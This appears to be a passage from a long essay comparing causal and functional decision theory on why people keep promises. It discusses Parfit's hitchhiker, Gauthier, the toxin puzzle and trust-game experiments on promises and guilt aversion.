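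A contract also works if the expected penalty is more than 2. For example, a fine of 10 that a court imposes three times in ten costs 3 on average, which is enough. Under a guarantee, a third person promises to cover Ben's loss, so he no longer needs to trust Ann. CDT recommends each of these arrangements when it costs less than it brings in, because it recognizes that Ann's deposit, for example, causes Ben to help her. But the arrangements do have costs, and people don't draw up contracts for small favours such as lending an umbrella.

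A causal decision theorist can also recommend acquiring a habit of keeping one's word, which is easier to arrange than a deposit. The deposit changes what Ann stands to gain tomorrow, so CDT recommends helping when tomorrow comes. The habit makes her more likely to help without changing what she stands to gain, so by CDT's standard she makes a mistake each time she acts on it at a loss. Causal decision theorists take the same view of a disposition to one-box.

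The habit is useful only if it is hard to drop, since other people have little reason to rely on an intention that its owner would gain by abandoning. But a habit this firm will also operate when nobody is watching and the people involved won't deal with each other again. CDT can therefore explain some of the honesty that defenders of FDT point to, as a side effect of a habit that benefits its owner overall. The tourist's tip may be an example. The drawback of this explanation is that it makes the tip itself a mistake.

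People can easily mistake precommitment for a departure from causal reasoning. *Newcomb's problem happened to me*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a marriage proposal as a real case of Newcomb's problem. The man, Joe, adopted a moral precommitment never to leave Kate if they married, and then proposed to her sincerely. The post says he became a follower of timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor. But Joe made the commitment before Kate answered. If his sincerity affected her answer, a follower of CDT who could bind himself could have done the same.

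### Caring about honesty

People may also keep their promises because they value doing so. Suppose a plumber repairs Clara's boiler, leaves a bill for $150 and then moves abroad. Clara has his bank details, but she is certain he will never chase the money and nobody will find out if she keeps it. If she cares only about money, she is $150 better off not paying. If she dislikes cheating as much as she would dislike losing $200, not paying leaves her the equivalent of $50 worse off ($150 − $200 = −$50), so CDT recommends paying. The same dislike would not be enough to make her pay a $250 bill, because cheating would then leave her the equivalent of $50 better off.

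Concern for the other person can have the same effect, as it did for the players who valued each other's scores as much as their own. Less concern would also be enough. In the same prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives the other's score more than two-thirds of the weight she gives her own will prefer to cooperate whatever the other player does.

These explanations can seem too easy. If the only evidence that Clara dislikes cheating is that she paid the bill, then citing the dislike just redescribes the payment. One could invent a similar preference for any act, and a theory that can fit every choice this way doesn't explain any of them. For example, CDT would recommend one-boxing to someone who enjoys leaving $1,000 behind.

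Whether a preference explains anything depends on what utilities are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views. On the first, theorists construct probabilities and utilities from people's choices, so that people choose as if they were maximising expected value. A man who is confused about betting might bet as if a coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, although earlier tosses have led him to believe the chance is 40%. The constructed probability would be 60%, which matches his bets but not his belief. On this view, the rule of maximising expected value requires only that a person's preferences be consistent. On the second view, utilities are real strengths of desire, which we can sometimes learn about from their causes or by introspection. Clara's dislike of cheating can explain why she paid only if it is a real desire of this kind.

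Testing this explanation requires measuring the preference separately from the choice it is supposed to explain. One could see whether Clara would pay a bill for $180 but not one for $250, how much she would spend to avoid being tempted, or whether she would return $150 that a bank had credited to her by mistake. The bank's error is especially useful because the bank didn't give her the money based on a prediction about her. If all these measurements put the strength of her preference near $200, CDT explains why she paid the plumber. If she would keep the bank's money, a general dislike of cheating is the wrong explanation, and it must matter to her that the plumber trusted her. Even then, she might simply like repaying trust, which is why experimenters have tried to separate such motives in the laboratory.

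Explanations that appeal to FDT have to pass a similar test. Anyone who says that Clara paid because the plumber had predicted her choice needs evidence, apart from the payment, that she reasoned this way.

### Do real Newcomb problems exist?

Some philosophers think CDT needs little defending here, because real people never face Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (Mackie 1977) concluded that the situation, as its inventors intended it, cannot occur. Richard Jeffrey, the leading early advocate of EDT, at first accepted Newcomb problems as genuine decisions. *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (Slezak 2013) recounts that he later compared them to Escher's drawing of a staircase that could not exist, although each step looks fine.

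In *Real-Life Newcomb Problems*, Briggs makes a more modest proposal that is easier to accept, which is to redescribe such cases. We redescribe Ann's problem in this way when we add next year's harvest to it, and Clara's when we give her a conscience.

José Luis Bermúdez takes a stronger position. As Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, reports, he argues that an ideal agent could not face a Newcomb problem at all. He relies on an argument known as the tickle defence. If a person knows her own beliefs and desires, and the prediction was based on them, then her act tells her nothing further about what the predictor did:

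P(prediction | motives and act) = P(prediction | motives)

EDT then gives the same advice as CDT. The weak point is the assumption that people know their own motives. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz objects that decision theory requires people only to choose well given their beliefs and desires, which they could do without knowing what those are. Even if Bermúdez is right, he has reconciled CDT with EDT, not with FDT.

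Bermúdez also rejects Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. He argues that players in a true one must treat each other's choices as independent, so a player who sees the other's choice as a reflection of her own is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, replies that this argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. The dispute matters little for everyday life, because CDT and FDT can recommend different choices to two people whose choices are linked by similar reasoning, whatever their situation is called.

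Terence Horgan, who defends one-boxing, points out that a chooser in Newcomb's problem must know that the prediction will probably match her act, without relying on evidence about which act she will choose. A long record of correct predictions would be good evidence of a match, even though we normally find out whether two things match by looking at both. Similarly, a student can be confident that the answers at the back of a textbook are correct before she has worked out any of them. The argument that Newcomb problems are impossible because no one could have such knowledge therefore seems to fail.

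In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed bases his case for real Newcomb problems on the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis showed that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem even if the players are only slightly alike. People often treat their own choices as a guide to what others will choose, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

Other writers think real cases are common. According to Spencer, the political scientist Robert Grafstein seems to believe the world is full of them. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls realistic versions plentiful. But it includes medical cases like the smoking lesion among them, and CDT and FDT agree on those.

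Spencer also mentions monetary policy as a possible example. Firms and workers set prices and wages according to whether they expect the central bank to tolerate inflation, and the bank then decides whether to do so. The example has the right structure because the forecast comes before the choice. But a central bank makes these decisions repeatedly and in public, so it has an ordinary causal reason to protect its reputation.

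### What is left for FDT

Everyday life supports FDT over CDT only in cases where none of these causal explanations applies. In such a case, the other person has already acted on a prediction of what the chooser will do, so her choice can no longer influence them. The two will have no later dealings, and there is no chance that anyone will find out what she did. She has not given a deposit or signed an enforceable contract, and she neither values keeping her word for its own sake nor cares about the person she would be cheating.

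Clara's bill is a case of this kind if she would feel no guilt about not paying. Under CDT, she should then keep the $150. Under FDT, she should pay if the plumber did the work first because he expected her to pay, and if he probably wouldn't have expected this had she been going to keep the money.

Few dealings meet all of these conditions. Ordinary people are most likely to cheat in the ones that do, because the usual motives for honesty are missing. Showing that everyday practice follows FDT would require evidence that people without those motives still pay.

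## Why keep a promise once its benefit has been received?

When Clara decides whether to pay the plumber, her boiler already works, and keeping the money won't break it again. Decision theorists usually discuss choices like hers through a more dramatic story by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once they arrive, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. She promises to pay, the driver believes her, and they reach the city.

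Under CDT, she should now break her promise. Paying would cost her $1,000 and cause nothing she wants, since the story leaves out reputation, gratitude and conscience. She should also break it under EDT, even though EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, taking one box is evidence that the unopened box contains the larger prize. The hitchhiker can already see that she is in the city, so paying would be evidence only that she is about to be $1,000 poorer.

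A hitchhiker who follows either theory can work this out while still in the desert. She then can't honestly say she will pay, so the driver will probably leave her there.

Under FDT, she should pay. She supposes that her decision procedure gives a certain answer to the question of whether to pay on arrival, and the driver's judgement varies with that answer. If death in the desert counts as zero, the two answers are worth:

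- **Pay:** 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- **Refuse:** 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Both figures allow for the chance that the driver leaves her behind. But she is standing in the city, so she knows this didn't happen.

### Updateless choice

The hitchhiker's choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with the rescue in place of the million and the fare in place of the thousand. A person who sees that both boxes are full knows that the predictor expected her to leave the thousand behind, just as the hitchhiker knows that the driver expected her to pay.

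Many people would still pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this is because death in the desert is a more vivid image, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions about such cases deserve little weight. But the moral explanation is also consistent with CDT, since people who pay because they feel they owe the driver care about more than money.

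FDT needs updateless choice to recommend paying, which means following the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in. When followers of CDT or EDT learn something, they discard the possibilities it rules out and compare acts within those that remain. A follower of FDT uses the same information to find out which part of her policy now applies. When the hitchhiker arrives in the city, she carries out the part about what to do on arrival. She still considers the possibility of being left in the desert when she compares policies, because the driver's decision depended on that part of her policy.

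She can do this without ignoring evidence. For example, her policy can be to carry an umbrella when it rains, as any sensible theory would recommend. Updateless choice differs from ordinary choice only when something else, such as another person's conduct, depended on what she would do in her present situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this advice partly by appealing to precommitment. Anyone who knew she would face the transparent boxes would want to bind herself to leave the thousand. If binding oneself is rational, they argue, so is predictably acting as if bound, which saves the cost of a contract. They also point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full, although information shouldn't harm someone who uses it well. But their main argument is that followers of FDT end up better off in these cases. Even a parent who believed in CDT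 would be glad to hear that her daughter followed FDT, and might want to keep her from reading decision theory textbooks.

Critics think MacAskill's Bomb case shows that updateless choice can't be right. The LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives a version in which a person alone at the end of the universe must take one of two boxes. She can see a bomb in the left box, and taking that box will burn her to death. Taking the right box will cover her room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor, now dead, would have put the bomb there only if it expected her to take the right box on seeing it, and its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

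FDT tells her to take the left box and burn. People with that policy almost never see a bomb, and they avoid the cleaning. According to the post, Schwarz calls this advice "insane".

The hitchhiker who pays her driver is following a policy that has saved her life, whereas the person looking at the bomb would die by following a policy that has done nothing for her. Promise-keeping supports at most the narrower principle that people should stick to a good policy once they have benefited from it. Someone could therefore accept that principle and still reject FDT's advice about the bomb.

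### A condition for keeping faith

Keeping promises does not always leave a person better off, even on average. Let B be the value of being trusted and c the later loss from keeping the promise. Let p be the chance that others trust a faithful person, and r the chance that they trust a faithless one. A person who isn't trusted gets nothing.

A faithful person gets B − c if others trust her, so she averages p(B − c). A faithless person gets the whole of B if others trust her, so she averages rB. Faithfulness therefore does better on average when:

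**p(B − c) > rB**

Dividing both sides by pB gives r/p < 1 − c/B. If keeping a promise takes away a tenth of the benefit, promise-keepers do better only if promise-breakers are trusted less than 90% as often. If it takes away half, promise-breakers must be trusted less than half as often. If nobody can tell the two apart, p equals r, and promise-keepers do worse whenever c is above zero. Experiments would have to measure how much p and r differ in real life.

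A causal decision theorist can accept the whole calculation, since it compares two kinds of people before anyone has decided whether to trust them. She will take it as a reason to become faithful, if she can. But once somebody has trusted her, she will compare B − c, what she gets if she keeps the promise, with B, what she gets if she breaks it.

FDT also requires that p and r differ because trust depends on whether the person would keep her promise. Suppose people with open, friendly faces win more trust and also happen to be more honest. Someone with a friendly face would win just as much trust if she were going to cheat, so the average difference in trust between honest and dishonest people gives her no reason to be honest. Her face plays the same role as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, which causes both smoking and cancer.

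### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier gave a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), long before FDT. According to Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), Gauthier contrasts two sorts of people. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if doing so is now best for her. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, as long as she does better than she would if nobody cooperated. In Hume's example, if Ann is a constrained maximiser, she helps Ben with his harvest after he has helped with hers, even though she would gain by staying at home.

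Suppose first that everyone can tell constrained maximisers from straightforward ones. With the prisoner's dilemma scores used earlier, two constrained maximisers get 3 each. In any other pair, each gets 1, because constrained maximisers don't cooperate with people who would cheat them. If a share m of the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 3m + (1 − m) = 1 + 2m, while a straightforward one always gets 1.

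Real people are harder to read. Gauthier called them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly reliably but not infallibly. Constrained maximisers will then sometimes miss a chance to cooperate with each other, and sometimes cooperate with a cheat. Let s be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. The averages become:

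- **Constrained:** 1 + 2ms − (1 − m)e
- **Straightforward:** 1 + 4me

If half the population is constrained, constrained people do better when s is more than 2.5 times e. If only one person in ten is constrained, s must be more than 6.5 times e. Being constrained is therefore riskier where constrained people are rare. The hitchhiker doesn't face this risk, because the driver acts first and cannot cheat her afterwards.

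Mintoff finds a gap in Gauthier's argument when two constrained maximisers choose at the same time. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, but neither has grounds to form that expectation first. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested identifying them instead by their readiness to return cooperation when they move second. People who have already received the benefit of a promise are moving second, so the gap doesn't affect them.

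### A proposal and a loan

The 2010 post *Newcomb's problem happened to me* describes Joe's marriage proposal to Kate with enough figures to test the condition. Kate wants Joe to be certain that he will never try to leave her. Joe thinks the marriage has a 90% chance of being happy, which he values at 125, and a 10% chance of being unhappy, which he values at −125. A marriage he will never leave is therefore worth 0.9 × 125 − 0.1 × 125 = 100 to him. Being free to leave would add 0.1 × 125 = 12.5 by saving him from the unhappy outcome.

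Joe gives Kate an 80% chance of accepting a sincere proposal. He thinks she would believe an insincere one half the time, so her chance of accepting it is 40%. In the terms of the condition, B is 112.5, c is 12.5, p is 0.8 and r is 0.4:

- **Sincere proposal:** 0.8 × 100 = 80
- **Insincere proposal:** 0.4 × 112.5 = 45

The post gives 40 for the insincere proposal because it omits the option to leave, but sincerity is better with or without that option. Insincerity would be better only if Kate's chance of accepting an insincere proposal were above 71%.

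Several commenters objected that this isn't Newcomb's problem, because Joe should precommit under CDT too. One commenter suggested a closer match, in which staying in an unhappy marriage corresponds to leaving the thousand dollars in a transparent box. The theories would then differ on whether Joe should stay if, years after the wedding, he were unhappy and had never managed to bind himself. Another commenter thought it would make no sense for him to stay just because Kate would never have married him if she had suspected he might leave.

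By then, an unhappy Joe would also lose 125 by staying, much more than 12.5, which is an average over happy and unhappy marriages. Updateless choice still requires him to stay, because staying was a good policy when unhappiness was only a 10% risk. This is harder to accept than paying a fare of a known size.

A promise with exceptions might suit both spouses better. One commenter said that if brain damage destroyed his empathy, he would want his wife to divorce him as quickly as possible.

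Joe's figures also leave out a third kind of suitor, who is sincere when he proposes and changes his mind later. He has the sincere man's 80% chance of acceptance and keeps the option to leave, so he averages 0.8 × 112.5 = 90, more than either of the others. Kate may be able to tell whether Joe means his promise today, but lasting faithfulness would be his better policy only if she could also tell whether he will still mean it in twenty years. Some commenters doubted that she could predict this better than the divorce statistics do.

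Lending is a more common example. *Newcomb’s Paradox occurs in real life*, an essay on Freethought Blogs, describes a borrower who gets $1,000 now and owes $1,200 at the end of the year. Lenders can sue defaulters or damage their credit scores, but according to the essay, they protect themselves mainly by refusing to lend to people they expect to default.

Suppose the borrower needs the money to repair her van, and having $1,000 now is worth as much to her as having $1,500 next year. Then B is $1,500 and c is $1,200, so faithfulness does better when $300p is greater than $1,500r. If a lender approves 90% of the people who would repay, faithfulness does better only if the lender approves fewer than 18% of the people who would default.

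| | Value of being trusted (B) | Cost of keeping faith (c) | How often faithless people can win trust before faithlessness pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% as often as faithful people |
| Joe | 112.5 | 12.5 | 89% as often |
| Borrower | $1,500 | $1,200 | 20% as often |

According to the essay, the lender only has to be a "moderately decent predictor", but the argument that the borrower should repay requires a very good one. Few ordinary bargains resemble that of the hitchhiker, who pays $1,000 to have her life saved. In practice, borrowers repay in large part because of the penalties for default, which give a follower of CDT a reason to repay too. The essay also acknowledges that some borrowers are better off declaring bankruptcy.

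### Deserving trust

Andrew Critch, who wrote the post about Joe, later made the bolder claim in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem* that it can be rational to act loyally solely to have deserved someone's trust in the past. People who have already benefited from that trust may feel that loyalty is now a waste, like finishing a bad meal because they paid for it. Critch thinks this feeling can rest on a mistake about where they are.

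His argument starts with a predictor who works by imagining a person's reasoning in detail. The imagined person sees a full box and has the same thoughts as the real one. Someone who sees a full box therefore can't be certain whether she is the real person or the imagined one, whose answer will determine what the predictor puts in the box. If she is the imagined person, she should clearly leave the thousand, provided she cares how much money the real person gets.

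One objection is that she can tell she is conscious, while a figure in someone's imagination may not be. Critch replies that her decision procedure can't make use of this difference. If her rule were to take both boxes when conscious and one box otherwise, a predictor would have to imagine her taking both to get her choice right.

This reply may work for a predictor who reproduces a person's reasoning step by step, but friends don't do that. Suppose Tom's friend lends him her car because he once returned her bicycle on time and admitted he had scratched it. Tom promises to refill the tank. His friend has judged him by his record, without working through the reasons he will weigh at the petrol station. Even if she imagines him there, she imagines almost none of what he sees and thinks. Tom can therefore be sure that he isn't a figure in her imagination, so Critch's argument gives him no reason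 to refill the tank.

A defender of FDT can reach the same conclusion without the uncertainty. The friend's trust may depend on how Tom makes decisions even if she has no copy of his reasoning. Perhaps a man who was going to break small promises would also have kept quiet about the scratch. But this argument needs evidence about Tom, which the thought experiment can't supply.

The uncertainty argument also gives little reason to prefer FDT to CDT, even in cases where the argument works. If Tom might be the imagined person, refilling the tank might cause his friend to lend him the car. CDT takes account of that possible effect, as it does in Neal's case of the conscious simulation.

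Critch's argument about weak predictors is stronger. He imagines a predictor who is perfect 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. If the guesses are like coin tosses, such a driver would trust 55% of faithful hitchhikers and 45% of faithless ones. Faithful hitchhikers would average $549,450 and faithless ones $450,000. Critch says the reason for loyalty grows with the value of the opportunity and with how well the other person understood you, which agrees with the condition.

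In a follow-up post, *Deserving Trust, II*, Critch distinguishes this from concern for reputation. When someone who trusted him can no longer check on or punish him, he asks whether she would have trusted him if she had imagined him doing what he is about to do. Tom can ask the same question about the car without doubting that he himself is real.

The post also describes how Critch came to care about the answer. As a boy he admired his father, who kept every promise he made. Later he fell in love and built a stack of rocks on a beach for the woman. He found that he wanted it to stay standing, though he never expected her to see it. A person with such feelings values trustworthiness for its own sake, so under CDT he should be loyal, but the story doesn't help show what someone without those feelings should do.

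### The toxin puzzle

The suitor who is sincere and later changes his mind does best on Joe's figures, but it is unclear whether anyone can choose to be like him. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You are then free not to drink.

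Earning the money is harder than it sounds, because if you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink. Kavka also rules out tricks such as hypnosis and the usual ways of precommitting, such as a contract that would cost you your savings if you didn't drink. Promising yourself to drink would help only if you were one of the unusual people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises.

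Kavka argues that you have a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence, so you can't form one just because having it would benefit you. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational people couldn't form this intention just by deciding to. Mele (2021), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, adds that the puzzle raises hard questions about what intending is and when it is rational.

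The problem remains even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, supposes that the illness is as bad as losing $100,000, and that the scanner recognises 90% of truthful statements and 80% of lies. Intending to drink and saying so has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. Falsely claiming the intention has an expected value of 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000. Wapner concludes that rational people will nevertheless have to lie and hope, because they know they won't drink. He knew of no experiment that had tested this on people.

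A hitchhiker who follows CDT has the same difficulty. She has an excellent reason to intend to pay, but once she has been rescued she will have no reason to pay. A follower of FDT can intend to pay or to drink the toxin, because she would carry out either intention. But she has reason to drink only if the scan's result depends on whether she will drink that afternoon. Kavka raises the possibility that past winners drank less often than past losers, and such evidence would suggest that drinking was pointless even under FDT.

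The two stories also differ in that the driver would lose her fare if the hitchhiker didn't pay, while the billionaire doesn't care whether anyone drinks the toxin. Readers who would pay the driver but not drink the toxin may be responding to what the hitchhiker owes her, which would make the hitchhiker case weaker evidence for FDT.

### Predicting oneself and deciding

The hitchhiker might seem to have nothing left to decide. The driver, who is right 99% of the time, believed she would pay, so she can infer that she almost certainly will.

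Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates the question of whether I will do something from the question of whether to do it. Evidence settles whether I will pay, and other people can ask that about me too. To settle whether to pay, I have to consider what counts in favour of paying, and my answer is an intention. The driver's record is good evidence that the hitchhiker will pay, but it doesn't give her a reason to pay or make the payment for her.

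Hieronymi argues that people can be certain of what they will decide and still have to decide it. Someone may know that she will marry her partner, and know it for the same reasons her best friend does. Deciding is pointless only when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, as with whether we will die some day. The hitchhiker's payment does depend on her decision, so she still has a choice even if the driver predicts it accurately.

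Confidence in one's own resolve can also be a reason to start something, such as adopting a child. People who lack this confidence have to plan around their later decisions, for instance by making a side bet that they will finish a piece of work. Hieronymi regards the need for such devices as an ordinary kind of weakness of will. But a hitchhiker who follows CDT needs them even if her will is strong. She expects to refuse to pay because her theory will recommend refusing when she arrives.

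### Resolute choice and the causal reply

The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009) discusses Gauthier, held that a rational person can be resolute, adopting the plan that is best overall and carrying it out even when she would choose differently if starting afresh. For a resolute hitchhiker, promising and paying are parts of one plan, which is worth far more than its cost.

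Gauthier reached a similar conclusion by considering dispositions. According to MacIntosh's outline in *Two Gauthiers?*, he argues that it is rational to acquire a cooperative disposition because of its benefits, and then rational to act on it towards others who share it.

Causal decision theorists reject the last step. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a robber threatening a man to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily very irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but his actions under its influence are not. Lewis took a similar view of one-boxers. A causal decision theorist can likewise want the hitchhiker to become someone who pays and still call the payment a mistake.

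Parfit's example shows that a useful disposition doesn't always make the acts it produces rational. Defenders of resolute choice can reply that the hitchhiker, unlike a drugged man, can explain why she is paying by pointing to the plan that saved her. But the plan has already saved her, and she will stay alive even if she keeps the money. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, says that a defender of drinking the toxin must show that there is a reason to drink and that it outweighs all the reasons not to. Pointing to the benefits of having intended to drink doesn't obviously show this.

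The causal reply implies, awkwardly, that a hitchhiker who thinks paying is a mistake needs a habit of keeping her word that will survive her own criticism, since the habit is useful only if it is hard to drop. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a flaw in CDT, because a correct theory ought to endorse its own use. They note that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that it can be rational to want to decide differently in future. That position is coherent, because a belief can harm the person who holds it and still be true.

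Schwarz has some sympathy with the view that an ideally rational person could bind herself by an act of will. The LessWrong post about the bomb proposes a compromise based on a similar idea, in which people commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. They can then think of paying the driver as loyalty to their past selves, without claiming that it is the best choice by decision theory's standards. According to the post, people who make this commitment will act as FDT recommends, even when they face the bomb.

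CDT could recommend committing to keep ordinary promises and nothing broader, if people can make such a commitment and it brings them enough trust. CDT and FDT could still disagree about someone who never made that commitment, is trusted anyway, and would feel no guilt about cheating the people who trust her.

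## What do experiments show about why people keep promises?

Economists have found that many people keep their promises in laboratory games between anonymous strangers who play together only once, even when keeping a promise costs them money. The players can't build a reputation or enforce a contract, so under CDT, a player who cares only about money should break any such promise.

### A promise in a trust game

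In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg paired up 460 participants at a Californian university. In each pair, the "partner" chose whether to trust the "decider", who chose whether to cooperate or cheat.

| | Decider gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Partner doesn't trust | $5 | $5 |
| Partner trusts, decider cooperates | $10 | $12 with a chance of 5/6, otherwise $0 |
| Partner trusts, decider cheats | $14 | $0 |

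The element of chance gave the decider cover, because a partner who ended up with nothing couldn't tell cheating from bad luck.

Without messages, 20 of 45 deciders (44%) cooperated. When deciders could first send their partners a written message, 28 of 42 (67%) did. Charness and Dufwenberg then raised the payoff for not trusting to $7 each, and messages increased cooperation from 25% to 49%. Messages from the partner to the decider didn't increase cooperation.

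Across both versions of the game, 79% of deciders who promised to cooperate did so (38 of 48). Of those who could have promised but didn't, 33% cooperated (14 of 43). Some of this gap may exist because people who already planned to cooperate were more likely to promise.

### Four explanations

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion: people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Let e be the probability that the decider thinks her partner assigns to her cooperating. A partner who trusts her then expects $10e on average, and gets nothing if she cheats. If the guilt she feels for each dollar of disappointment is as bad as losing g dollars, cheating is worth 14 − 10ge to her and cooperating is worth 10. She does better by cooperating if ge is greater than 0.4. With g at 0.5, for example, she cooperates if she thinks her partner is more than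 80% sure that she will. A promise can therefore become credible by raising the partner's expectations, which increases the guilt of cheating.

People may instead value keeping their word, whatever anyone expects. They may also keep promises out of habit, because breaking them usually has consequences in daily life. Or they may reason as functional decision theory prescribes, treating their choice as determining what their partner predicted.

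Only the last explanation requires FDT, since CDT can account for preferences and useful habits.

Guilt aversion is easy to confuse with functional reasoning because both make the partner's expectations important. A guilt-averse person responds to how much her partner expects, wherever that expectation came from, while a person who follows FDT considers whether her partner would have expected less if she had been going to cheat.

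The explanations lead to different predictions in three situations. The last row of the table assumes that the person cares only about money.

| Motive | Partner couldn't tell keepers from cheats | New partner, who holds someone else's promise | Promise never reached the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Cooperates if the partner expects it | Treats the new partner like the old one | Cooperates less, if the partner now expects less |
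| Valuing one's word | Cooperates | Cooperates less, having promised this person nothing | Cooperates |
| Habit | Cooperates | Hard to say | Probably cooperates |
| Having been predicted | Cheats | Cooperates less | Cheats |

### Replacing the partner

Charness and Dufwenberg found that deciders who cooperated thought their partners expected more of them. In the original game with notes, cooperators guessed on average that their partners put the chance of cooperation at 73%, while those who didn't cooperate guessed 45%. This fits guilt aversion, but the decision could instead have shaped the guess. Vanberg (2008) points out in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* that people who have decided to cooperate may assume that others can predict it.

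Vanberg separated the effect of promises from that of expectations by switching partners. The participants, 192 students in Jena, played eight rounds with a new person each time. Two players exchanged short messages, and a computer then chose one of them as the decider. The payoffs for cooperating and cheating were the same as before, but in euros, and the partner made no decision. In half the pairs, the computer replaced the partner with someone from another pair. Only the decider learned of the switch, and the decider could read what the new partner had been promised.

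Deciders who had promised to cooperate did so 73% of the time with their original partner. They cooperated only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, although they thought this partner expected cooperation about as much as the original one did. When the new partner had received no promise, they thought the partner expected less, but they still cooperated 52% of the time. Switching partners hardly changed cooperation among deciders who had made no promise, so losing a familiar chat partner doesn't explain the drop.

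Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their word. The drop would also make sense if people were reasoning about having been predicted, since the new partner had never had a chance to predict the decider. But in this game, the decider was paid whether or not anyone trusted her. A selfish follower of FDT would have a reason to cooperate only because the computer might have made her the partner instead. A policy of cooperating costs her €4 in the half of cases where she decides, or €2 on average. In the other half, she gains €10 on average if her policy leads the other player to cooperate. The policy therefore pays only if the other player is at least 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate with someone who would do the same than with someone who wouldn't. Valuing one's word is a much simpler explanation.

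In *Promises and Partner-Switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021) repeated the switch in Charness and Dufwenberg's game with 226 students in Rome and got the opposite result. Deciders who had made a promise cooperated 74% of the time with their original partner and 70% of the time with a new partner who had received someone else's promise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate fell to 59% with a new partner who had received no promise. These deciders seemed to care about what their partner expected, not who had made the promise.

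Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that Vanberg's players, who sent messages back and forth, felt bound by an agreement, while a one-sided promise works mainly through expectations. They acknowledge that students in Rome and Jena may follow different norms.

The Rome experiment is also the better test of functional reasoning, because the partner had to choose whether to trust, and the switch came after that choice. A decider's original partner had no reason to care how she would treat a replacement, and the replacement had trusted someone else. A selfish decider who reasoned about having been predicted should therefore have cooperated much less after a switch, unless she thought all the deciders reasoned alike. The small drop in cooperation suggests that few deciders who kept their promises reasoned this way.

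### Changing what the partner expects

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, changed the partner's expectations without breaking the link between promiser and partner. In their experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played eight rounds with different people. The decider sent a message, and the partner either ended the game, leaving them $2 each, or stayed in. A random device then determined whether the decider could share anything. A reliable device allowed sharing five times in six, and an unreliable one only once in six. Both players knew which device they had.

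For each device, the decider chose how much to share if sharing was possible. Her five options ranged from keeping $14 and giving nothing to keeping $10 and giving her partner $12. With the unreliable device, her partner expected little even from an honest promiser.

Deciders who had promised to share gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among those who hadn't promised, the difference was not statistically significant. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people dislike disappointing expectations that their own promises support. This could explain why Vanberg's deciders ignored expectations that someone else had created, though not why the deciders in Rome responded to them.

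What promisers think their partners expect has a real but small effect on how much they give. Promisers thought their partners expected about $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. That is a difference of $5.90, but gifts fell by only 60 cents, so most of what promisers gave must have had some other cause. Functional reasoning doesn't explain the 60 cents, because partners had decided to stay in before they learned which device they had.

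### Did partners trust the right people?

In Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, a player who is trusted can earn up to $9 more than one who is not, but gives up $4 of that by cooperating. By the condition given earlier, a selfish follower of FDT should cooperate only if partners trust cheats less than 56% as often as they trust cooperators (1 − 4/9). In the version where each player gets $7 if trust is withheld, the limit is 43%.

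In Charness and Dufwenberg's data, 30 of the 38 deciders who promised and cooperated had partners who trusted them (79%), as did eight of the ten who promised and cheated (80%). Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that partners could tell from a note who would keep a promise. Promising increased trust, since only 37% of partners trusted a decider who hadn't promised, but intending to keep the promise seems not to have increased it further.

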